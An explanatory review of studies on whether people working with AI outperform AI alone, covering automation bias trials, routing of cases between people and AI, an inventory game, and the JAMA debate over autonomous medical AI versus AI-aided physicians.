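| Heart traces | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 29% | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 49% | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 39% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 63% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
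| Growths in the large bowel | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 42% | 5.5% | 15.5% |
| Spine X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 86% | 11.2% | 24.6% |

The doctors were more accurate with the AI than without it in all seven tasks, but doctors using the AI were more accurate than the AI alone only in the last three, where the doctors alone had already been more accurate than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same reversal.

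The four failures seem to have happened mainly because the doctors turned down good advice. By the study's counts for those tasks, when the doctors were wrong at first and the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer 66% of the time. Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but when the doctors were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their right answer 86% of the time.

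Having people answer first may have contributed, since people tend to defend an answer they have committed to. The AI was simulated in five of the seven tasks, including all four failures, so its errors may not resemble those of a real system. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at each case a second time.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a doctor who takes an AI's advice seriously can use it badly by wrongly assuming that the AI relied on different evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. If both do, and they used different evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

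But suppose the AI reads the same X-ray as the doctor and flags exactly the same patients. Its agreement then adds no information, and the chance that a flagged patient is ill is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the AI's flag as independent confirmation will think the chance is 83.1% and may treat a patient who is probably healthy.

In the February 2026 model, the effect of showing someone the AI's answer has two parts, the value of any new information in the answer and the harm from combining it badly with what the person already knows. If the harm is larger, a person who sees an informative answer does worse than one who sees nothing. This could never happen to someone who weighed the evidence perfectly, because they could always ignore the advice.

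The model describes both partners as estimating an unknown quantity from a shared pool of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Precision is one divided by the variance of a partner's errors, and r is the AI's precision divided by the person's. Take someone with no prior expectation who weighs each estimate by its precision and ignores the overlap. If the person's own average squared error is 1, the AI's is 1/r, and the error of the person with AI is

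(1 + r + 2λr) / (1 + r)²

Comparing the three errors shows when each arrangement is best.

| Overlap (λ) | Seeing the AI's answer helps the person if r is | The AI alone does better than the pair if r is |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | any value | above 3.3 |
| 50% | any value | above 1.6 |
| 80% | above 0.6 | above 1.16 |

With little overlap, even a weak AI helps the person, and the person improves on the AI until the AI is more than three times as precise as the person. With 80% overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse, and the two together do better than either alone only when they are almost equally precise.

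Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap between a person's information and an AI's depends mostly on the field and stays roughly constant as the AI improves, as long as the AI draws on the same kinds of information. A doctor who examines a patient by hand has evidence that the software lacks, while one who reads the same image as the software has much less to add. They conclude that a sufficiently capable AI eventually does better alone unless people get better at using it. This follows from their model, which assumes that people never learn to discount repeated evidence, but the paper doesn't test this on real decisions.

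Overlap can also arise during a conversation. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft with 70 US physicians. In 58 exchanges the researchers analysed, when a physician gave the AI three suggested diagnoses first, it included all three in its own answer 48% of the time. When the AI answered first, the two lists shared all three diagnoses only 3% of the time. A physician who shares a hunch before asking for a second opinion may therefore get the hunch back and mistake it for confirmation.

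### Trials with planted errors

People can also follow wrong advice from an AI when they had good reason to reject it. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, and researchers test for it by deliberately adding errors to the AI's answers.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references. Half received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases.

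Bihorac describes one planted error in the case of a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and cited a muscle test that did not appear in the case.

Physicians offered error-free AI advice averaged 84.9% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

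The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. Its results do allow a rough estimate of the override condition. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, it must have been right in about 62% of the cases with errors. The first group was wrong in 9.5% of cases even though its advice was right. With c at 0.62 and v at 0.095, these physicians would do better than the AI alone if it was right less than about 87% of the time, and worse if it was right more often. With so few physicians and cases, the true threshold could be well above or below 87%.

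An earlier study, led by Sarah Jabbour in 2023, did measure how people performed without AI. As Bihorac reports, 457 clinicians in 13 US states assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the AI had used recovered little of the loss. The highlighting could have exposed the bias only if clinicians recognised that the AI was using the wrong parts of the image.

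Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table below applies the override condition to the results.

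| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | They lower the accuracy of an AI above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

The suggestions in the main set were right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than that, and only slightly. When a suggestion was wrong, even they gave the right rating less than half the time.

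These figures depend on the conditions of the experiments as well as on the doctors. In all the experiments where the error rate is known, the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. When errors are rare, people may check less carefully and correct a smaller share of the errors. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than real ones, because real errors probably occur more often in cases that people also find confusing.

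There is only weak evidence that asking doctors to decide before they see the AI's answer makes them more accurate. In the Stanford and Microsoft trial, physicians averaged 82% when they gave the first opinion and 85% when the AI did, a difference that chance could explain. In another experiment that Bihorac describes, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not make them more accurate overall. One possible reason, based on the counts from Campagner and colleagues, is that a doctor who answers first is less likely to copy the AI's errors but may also keep their own.

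### Choosing who decides each case

A hospital, for example, could let the AI decide most cases and send only some to a doctor. Researchers call this *routing*. Perfect routing would use the person's answer exactly when the AI was wrong and the person was right. Its accuracy would be the AI's accuracy plus the share of cases where only the person was right.

Two 2026 studies measured how often people are right when AI is wrong, and how much accuracy could be gained by routing each question to one or the other. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 420 people to questions about facts, long texts, specialist knowledge and deception. On the test questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the participants was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the AI wrong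 on 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing would have scored about 78%. The best method they tested scored 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the AI alone.

The methods relied on confidence, usually sending a question to people when the AI was unsure. This failed because the AI was often about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The best methods therefore left almost every question to the AI. The study was also far too small to reliably detect a gain of 0.4 points. Its participants were not experts, and experts might have corrected more errors.

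*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study, run in October, with 416 people and 3,957 questions. Many of the questions concerned the behaviour of AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, scored 62.5%, and Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3%. The people were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, so perfect routing, which uses the right answer whenever either partner has it, would have scored 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and partners, the best routing rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better partner alone. The researchers picked those rules by their results on the test questions, which should have made the rules look better than they were.

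The 12.7% is probably too high for ordinary work, because Shi and colleagues left out question sets on which AI already scored 70% or more. It also counts lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, someone who tosses a coin will be right on about half of the questions the AI gets wrong. If the AI is right 65.3% of the time, perfect routing between the AI and the coin would add about 17 points, but no router could achieve that gain because nothing distinguishes the lucky tosses from the others. Even very good routing methods would therefore gain less than perfect routing.

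Still, people's errors differed usefully from the AI's. Pairing people with either Sonnet or Google's Gemini gave a higher ceiling (78.1% to 79.1% on the test questions) than pairing the two models with each other (74.9%).

That difference was smaller among people who had AI help. One form of help showed three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people with this help were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for people without help. On the questions Sonnet got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher than that of people without help. Overall accuracy was 61.7% with help and 62.5% without, so looking only at that figure would have hidden the loss of almost half the useful corrections. Shi and colleagues treat these as observational comparisons, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

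Xu and colleagues found something similar when people were given two candidate answers to the questions where the AI was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and only 5.3 on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

The researchers also divided each question into parts and gave people the parts the AI was unsure about. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but didn't raise it on questions about deception. In one kind of failure, the AI split a suspicious conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, and no one was asked to judge whether the other party was being deceptive. The samples for each kind of question were small, but this failure suggests that dividing the work may not help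 when the AI has misunderstood the task, because it will probably divide the task badly too.

A more promising approach is to give people evidence without the AI's verdict, which informs them without giving them an answer to copy. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work on fact-checking in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the AI's conclusion.

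### A stock-ordering game

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found synergy in a classroom experiment with 69 participants. Each participant played a manager who decided how much of a product to order in each period. Unsold stock cost money to keep, running out lost sales, and deliveries could arrive late or never.

The participants worked in three ways. In one, a conventional formula recommended an order and the participant made the final decision. In another, a language model adjusted the formula's recommendation and explained its reasoning before the participant decided. In the third, the model placed the orders and the participant could give it advice every four periods. The researchers also ran the formula and the model without people.

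| Who decided | Average profit score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Participant with the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model with the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model with the formula, advised by a participant | 0.464 |
| Participant with the language model and the formula | **0.534** |

Participants who made the final decision with the model's help did about 11% better than the model alone. They reacted to sudden changes in demand, ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached, and noticed when deliveries had been lost. The formula kept counting lost orders as stock on the way, and the model sometimes failed to correct this.

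Several things made this task well suited to people working with AI. The model made many errors for participants to correct. A missing delivery is easier to notice than a subtle shadow on a scan, and participants saw the results of their orders in every period. They could also adjust an order slightly instead of only accepting or rejecting it. The advantage disappeared when they could only give occasional advice, which suggests that how people take part matters, as well as whether they do.

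The average could have risen even if no participant did better with the model than the better of the two would have done alone. Suppose weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it. Each player would only match the better of the two, but the group's average could still exceed both the model's score and the average of people without it. Baek and colleagues could not observe the same person playing the same game with and without the model, so they compared the spread of scores across people. They estimate that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the game, did better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone. The average gain per person was clearly positive in only one of the three games.

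Participants in the "human alone" baseline had the formula, as is normal in stock management, so they were not unaided. The study's wider tests used small, fast models such as Gemini 3 Flash, and a stronger model would leave people fewer errors to correct.

### What a small gain costs

Finding synergy isn't enough to decide whether to keep the person. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that the measure compares the pair only with the person alone and the AI alone. A poor doctor and a poor AI can show synergy and still be dangerous together. Synergy can also be measured only after the right answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI about a current patient.

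The measure also leaves out the size of the gain and the work needed to achieve it. Where a law requires a person to decide, an organisation has to pay for that work regardless. Otherwise, it can compare the cost of review with the errors avoided. For example, a reviewer might correct 30% of an AI's errors and overturn one in a thousand of its right answers. If the AI is right 90% of the time, reviewing 10,000 cases would reduce the number of errors by about 291, or one for every 34 reviews. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer would reduce it by about 20, or one for every 500 reviews. At one minute per review, that is more than eight hours of work for each error avoided.

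## Medicine: does care by AI alone beat care by doctors using AI?

Having a doctor review an AI system's answers costs money even when the review helps. In an August 2026 essay in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, four writers argued that in much of medicine such review will soon make the answers worse. The essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, is by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist who once advised the White House on health policy; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania; the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla; and his son Neal Khosla, who runs a healthcare company.

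They were arguing against Robert Wachter, who chairs the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. His book *A Giant Leap* predicts that doctors aided by AI will give the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". Wachter answered the essay in a post called "On Straw Men and Doormen". He then published a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, which he briefly introduced, in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026).

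### The argument and its authors

The essay's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI already matches or beats licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend, and managing chronic diseases.
2. Where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people working with AI.
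3. AI alone will therefore soon give better care at these tasks than doctors can, with or without AI.

Emanuel and his co-authors expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030. They exclude surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they also exclude radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

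Some of the authors could profit if regulators accepted the argument. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online primary care company, and that Neal Khosla is Curai's chief executive. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. These interests are a good reason to check which studies the authors chose, but they don't change what the studies found. The doctors' associations on the other side also have an interest, since they are defending their members' work.

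The paper sets aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet it relies on results from GPT-4, which is also out of date. There is a case for this, because if an old model beat doctors, a newer one probably would too, while an old model's loss reveals little about newer models. But this rule keeps old models' lucky wins and discards their unlucky losses, which makes AI's record look better than it was.

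### What a doctor adds to the AI's score

The essay bases its second premise mainly on Vaccaro and colleagues' synthesis of 106 experiments. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. That finding is too weak to establish the premise, because it doesn't show that doctors with AI did worse.

Three studies scored doctors alone, doctors with AI and AI alone. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians six written cases and let some of them use GPT-4. In 2025, the same group tested 92 physicians on treatment decisions, and McDuff and colleagues used a Google model and 20 internists to test performance on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, collects the results.

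| Study | What the score measures | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Right diagnosis among the first ten suggestions | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Ethan Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Treatment decisions | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

AI alone had the highest score each time, consistent with the essay's argument, but its lead over doctors with AI ranged from 16 points to less than one. In the study of treatment decisions, using the AI raised doctors' scores almost to the level of the AI alone. That study is also the closest to what most patients want from a doctor, though it used only five cases.

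Emanuel attributes the losses to errors that doctors add when they overrule the AI. In an interview (Southwick 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*), he imagines an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. The override condition supports his explanation in that case. A doctor who corrected 30% of the AI's errors would still make the results worse overall by overturning more than about one in 3,300 of its right answers, and few doctors could stay below that rate.

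Medical AI was far less than 99.9% accurate in the studies that the two sides discuss. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), for example, gave OpenAI's o1 the records of 76 emergency patients. At triage, it named the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians. The same reviewing doctor would improve on an AI of that accuracy unless she overturned more than about 15% of its right answers. Newer models are better than o1, so doctors have fewer errors to correct, but the second premise still describes a tendency that depends on how accurate the AI is and how often doctors reject its good advice. Teaching doctors to reject good advice less often might help as much as removing them.

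Many doctors who resist the conclusion that AI alone does better accept some of the evidence for it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a 2026 article in the journal *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, accepts that AI alone can do better at complex medical reasoning than people who have the same AI, but adds that such tests don't cover the breadth of clinical practice. Wachter agrees that AI will often beat doctors at diagnosis and treatment decisions when it has "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may sometimes get in its way.

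### From written cases to patients

AI has a large lead in diagnosis when the case facts are curated. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. The different numbers of cases can't explain the gap, because even if o3 was right on all 75 cases the internists didn't see, it must have been right on about half of the 302 they did. A few studies since 2024 have found doctors equal or better, including at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and cases with unusual features.

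But someone has to collect the facts before anyone can write up a case. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* criticizes headlines about an emergency-room study for overlooking this. The model suggested diagnoses from the notes of emergency staff, who had interviewed and examined the patients and decided which tests to order.

An invented example shows how much getting the facts from patients can matter. Suppose an AI finds the right diagnosis in 95% of cases when it has the important facts and in 30% when it doesn't, and it gets those facts in 80% of its conversations with patients. It will be right 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 30 = 82% of the time. Now suppose a doctor is right in 85% of cases with the facts and 30% without them, but gets them in 95% of conversations. The doctor will also be right about 82% of the time, even though the AI would score ten points higher on written cases that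 include the facts.

In the best-known attempt to test the conversation as well, Tu and colleagues (2025) evaluated Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) using actors who played patients in 159 scenarios, modeled on the practical exams that medical students take. Each actor typed messages to AMIE in one consultation and to one of 20 primary care physicians in another, without knowing which was which. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 78% of scenarios, compared with 66% for the physicians. Its top three diagnoses included the right one in 90% of scenarios, compared with 76% for the physicians.

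Expert physicians also judged how well each had gathered information. Emanuel and Baker-Butler quote figures showing that the experts rated AMIE's questioning about the patient's complaint favourably 97% of the time and the physicians' questioning 50% of the time. For past illnesses the figures were 85% and 50%, and for medication 68% and 45%.

So AMIE asked better questions as well as drawing better conclusions, and it did this using an old Google model, PaLM 2. The main weakness of the comparison is that the consultations took place by text chat. Physicians normally see and hear their patients, and few of them had worked through live text chat before. The test therefore resembles ordinary practice at an online clinic that treats people by text more than it resembles a family doctor's usual work. The actors also worked from prepared cases, so they probably gave clearer answers than a frightened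 patient would.

Later Google studies used harder tests. In one, the actors could send photographs of skin, heart traces and medical documents. In another, the actors returned for several visits, and graders found the AI's plan for the first visit appropriate in 95% of 100 scenarios, compared with 72% for physicians. Both studies still used text chat and actors. None of these studies tested physicians using the AI, so they support the first premise but provide no evidence about the second.

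For the other side, Wachter cites the experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which chatbots did very well on written scenarios but members of the public using the same chatbots did badly. He argues that patients "usually don't know what elements of a case are important", so a doctor has to draw them out.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler call it "just a bad study". Participants read about someone else's symptoms and described them to the chatbot, and details got lost. A participant might read that a patient had the worst headache of their life and report only a "bad headache". Someone who had the headache would describe it properly, they argue, so the study shows only that laypeople should not relay a patient's symptoms to an AI.

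They are right that the participants' position was artificial, but AMIE's actors were playing other people too, and in real life parents often describe their children's symptoms and adults often speak for elderly relatives. A more important difference may be that Google built AMIE to take a medical history, while Bean and colleagues tested general chatbots and left the participants to decide what to mention. The experiment is therefore good evidence about people who consult an ordinary chatbot at home, at least with the older models it used, but weak evidence about a system that a health service has designed to ask the questions.

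### The 461 virtual visits

A study by Zeltzer and colleagues comes closest to testing the disputed question, because it used real patients and compared AI with doctors who could see the AI's advice. Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely on it heavily. Patients of an online urgent care service answered about 25 questions in a chat with software from K Health. The software also read their medical records, then recommended a diagnosis and treatment. A doctor who could see the recommendations met with the patient by video or chat and made the decision.

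Physicians then rated the AI's decisions as optimal or reasonable in 86% of cases and the doctors' in 79%. Unlike in most earlier studies, the AI got these cases directly from patients, so the result is some evidence that AI can beat doctors even when no doctor has first organized the facts.

Shahriar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, traces how the researchers arrived at their 461 visits:

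| Step | Visits left out | Visits remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | | 1,023 |
| Kept only common complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary | 290 | 733 |
| Dropped incomplete records | 94 | 639 |
| Dropped visits where the AI was not confident enough to advise | 133 | 506 |
| Dropped visits where the clinician was not a physician | 45 | 461 |

The AI abstained in 133 of 639 visits (21%), even among simple complaints with complete records. A doctor had to treat those patients without its advice, and the comparison leaves them out. In the other visits, the AI scored seven points higher than the doctors. If it had also advised on the 133 visits, it would have lost its overall lead only by scoring about 27 points lower than the doctors on them. That is possible, since its confidence was lowest in those visits, but nobody measured how it would have done.

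Abstaining is sensible for a medical system, but a clinic that used this one would need doctors for at least a fifth of its patients. That makes it a way of dividing patients between AI and doctors rather than care by AI alone. The result supports letting the AI decide only the cases it is confident about.

The grading is a bigger worry because the graders knew which decisions came from the AI, and K Health, which sponsored the study, took part in the grading and the analysis. Eight K Health employees are also co-authors. The AI and the doctor disagreed in some way in 199 visits, and in 111 of these the graders found at least one decision inadequate or potentially harmful. They faulted the doctor in 71 and the AI in 40. If bias led them to fault the doctor instead of the AI in 16 of those visits, an unbiased panel would have faulted the two about equally often.

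The graders' first ratings also differed so much in 114 of the 199 visits that a third grader was needed, which is a lot for visits about coughs and urinary infections. Shahriar objects that the paper does not explain what the graders disagreed about or whether the final discussion favoured the AI.

It is also unclear how much the doctors used the advice. If many of them never read the recommendations, the study partly compared AI alone with doctors alone. In that case, a hospital could improve its results by making the advice harder to miss, while leaving the decision to the doctor.

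### Better decisions and healthier patients

Zeltzer's graders judged decisions, and nobody checked whether the AI's choices would have made the patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the JAMA essay, focuses on this problem. Hospitals have long assessed quality with a scheme by Avedis Donabedian. It distinguishes structures (such as staff and equipment), processes (such as making the right diagnosis) and outcomes (such as whether the patient recovers). Ranji argues that hospitals spent decades improving processes that were easy to measure and often found that patients did no better. Most studies in which AI beats doctors measure processes, and many use simulated patients.

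His example is a trial in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Mateen, Denniston, Riley and colleagues. It took place in 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a primary care chain. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. The researchers randomly gave 52 of them a record system with an AI tool and 51 the same system without it. According to epocrates, the tool checked each note in the background and showed a green, yellow or red alert when it found a problem with the diagnosis or treatment. The clinical officers decided what to change, and patients never saw the tool.

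In an earlier study of the tool, covering about 40,000 visits, clinicians who used it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors (Muriuki, 2025, *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*). In the randomised trial, reviewers who did not know which group a record came from also found fuller notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group.

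The patients' health hardly differed between the two groups. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days, the main outcome, for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. ReachMD's *AI Clinical Support Tool Improved Primary Care Decisions* (2026) reports that hospital admissions, deaths and satisfaction were also similar, though the AI group spent less on antibiotics.

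The raw failure rate was slightly lower in the group without AI, but the researchers' adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favours the group with it. Adjustment can reverse a small difference if, by chance, one group of clinical officers saw sicker patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have cut the odds of failure by almost half or raised them slightly. The trial found no significant difference, but it didn't rule out a useful benefit. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

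Decisions could improve without a visible change in health, because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. About 98% of the patients in both groups had no treatment failure. Suppose the AI prevents 50 wrong treatment plans per 1,000 patients, and one wrong plan in 50 leads to a failure that the right plan would have avoided. The AI would then prevent one failure per 1,000 patients, lowering the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.9%. A trial would need about 300,000 patients in each group to detect that difference reliably.

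This weakens Ranji's argument a little. If only trials of that size could show a benefit, health services would have to judge AI for minor illness partly by its decisions, as they already judge doctors. But 50 better plans don't necessarily mean 50 healthier patients, so researchers should estimate how often each kind of error leads to harm and report that estimate alongside the error count.

The Kenyan trial also doesn't test the claim in the JAMA essay, because no patient received care from AI alone. AI advised clinical officers, who were free to ignore its alerts. A supporter of Emanuel could blame the modest result on that freedom, and a supporter of Wachter could say that AI alone would have missed whatever the officers noticed. The trial's results don't support one explanation over the other. The findings may also not carry over to richer countries, where care starts from a higher standard,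 according to University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

### What else a doctor does

Wachter now expects AI to learn to extract an accurate account of a case from a confused conversation, which he once thought would remain a human skill. He still disagrees about the things a doctor does besides diagnosing and choosing a treatment, and about how long patients will keep valuing them.

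The "doormen" in his title come from an anecdote by the advertising executive Rory Sutherland, which Kinkead retells in *AI and the Hotel Doorman*. A hotel decides that its doorman's job is to open the door, so it installs an automatic door and dismisses him. It then finds that he also called taxis, kept the entrance safe and recognised returning guests. A hospital that defined a doctor's job as five cognitive tasks might make the same mistake.

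Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. They cite an estimate that doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. Between 15% and 35% of older people living outside institutions receive drugs that experts consider unsuitable for their age. If a doctor's involvement lowers accuracy, keeping the doctor for their other contributions harms patients' health.

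The figures show that existing care is bad, which is a fair reason to want something better, but not how many of the current errors AI would avoid or how many new ones it would make. Emanuel himself told Southwick that nobody has a good count of how often doctors misdiagnose patients and that researchers need one for comparison.

Both sides also assume that keeping a doctor involved means letting the doctor overrule the AI. The losses in the second premise come from doctors who overrule good advice or stick to a wrong diagnosis. Examining a patient, explaining an illness or noticing that someone can't afford the pills doesn't require overruling the AI's diagnosis. A clinic could keep a doctor for these tasks and let the AI's diagnosis stand unless the doctor found a new fact, such as a lump the patient hadn't mentioned. The AI could then reconsider its diagnosis. Nobody in the dispute has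 tested this arrangement, but it might keep most of what Wachter values with little loss of accuracy.

The AMA's reply goes further than Wachter's. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that doctors have to stay in the loop. He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency room, and he questioned whether carrying out a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine. A framework the AMA published that week lists human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology among a physician's lasting duties.

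Whyte's chest-pain example is persuasive because a heart attack needs people and equipment immediately, but the JAMA essay doesn't claim that AI can provide them. The narrower question is who should diagnose the pain, and a patient's preference would reasonably depend on who is more often right. Appealing to "clinical judgement" doesn't settle that question either, since clinical judgement is largely what the studies tried to measure.

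Accuracy figures are less help in deciding who should be accountable for a patient's care. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises an article by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman. They accept that AI increasingly matches or beats doctors at diagnosis, but argue that a human clinician must still weigh the patient's circumstances, take on the risk and answer for the result. The best treatment can differ between two people with the same disease if one of them fears surgery more than an early death, and a correct diagnosis doesn't reveal that preference.

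An AI can ask about such fears, though, and may have more time to listen. A person or institution can also be accountable for a decision without making it, as a hospital is for the output of its laboratory machines. Parsons and Rodman make a strong case that someone must answer for the treatment, but that doesn't mean the same person has to check every diagnosis. Emanuel accepts that it is still legally unclear who would be liable when an AI working alone makes a mistake, and that health insurers have no established way to pay for its care.

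Politicians have since made broader claims. *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports that in late September the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", and that doctors' groups objected. Even if Kennedy is right, that wouldn't show that AI alone gives better care, because a patient who gets a second opinion also has a first one from a doctor and has to choose between them.

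### The trial that would settle it

The cardiologist Eric Topol called the essay's conclusion "unproven" because the studies did not come from real medical practice. Emanuel largely agrees that studies from real practice are scarce, and says they are hard to run because of a lack of rules on approval, liability and payment. But regulators will want such studies before they write permissive rules.

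A trial could answer the question for one kind of care by randomly assigning patients to three groups. Doctors with their ordinary reference books would treat one group, doctors with a current AI system would treat another, and the AI alone would treat the third. The researchers would count outcomes such as deaths, emergency admissions and failed treatments, and ask patients about their experience. People who didn't know which group a patient belonged to would judge the outcomes.

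The third group needs a rule for emergencies, because no ethics committee would let an AI continue alone while a patient collapsed. Researchers should count the outcomes of patients the AI passes to a doctor as part of the AI group. Otherwise the trial would repeat the problem with the 133 missing visits. The trial should also report how often the AI passed patients to a doctor, because a system that does so for half its patients is not really working alone.

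The choice of patients would decide whether the trial was affordable. These are approximate sizes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two groups:

| Outcome | Change to detect | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure in ordinary primary care | 2.0% to 1.6% | 17,000 |
| Treatment failure in sicker patients | 10% to 8% | 3,200 |
| Blood pressure under control | 50% to 55% | 1,600 |

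Chronic disease looks like the best place to start. Blood pressure, for example, is easy to measure, lowering it prevents strokes, and adjusting medicines involves many small decisions that an AI could make from readings taken at home. In a 2023 randomised trial cited in the JAMA essay, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, while patients under standard care from physicians took more than 56 days. However, choosing an insulin dose is a much narrower decision than making a diagnosis.

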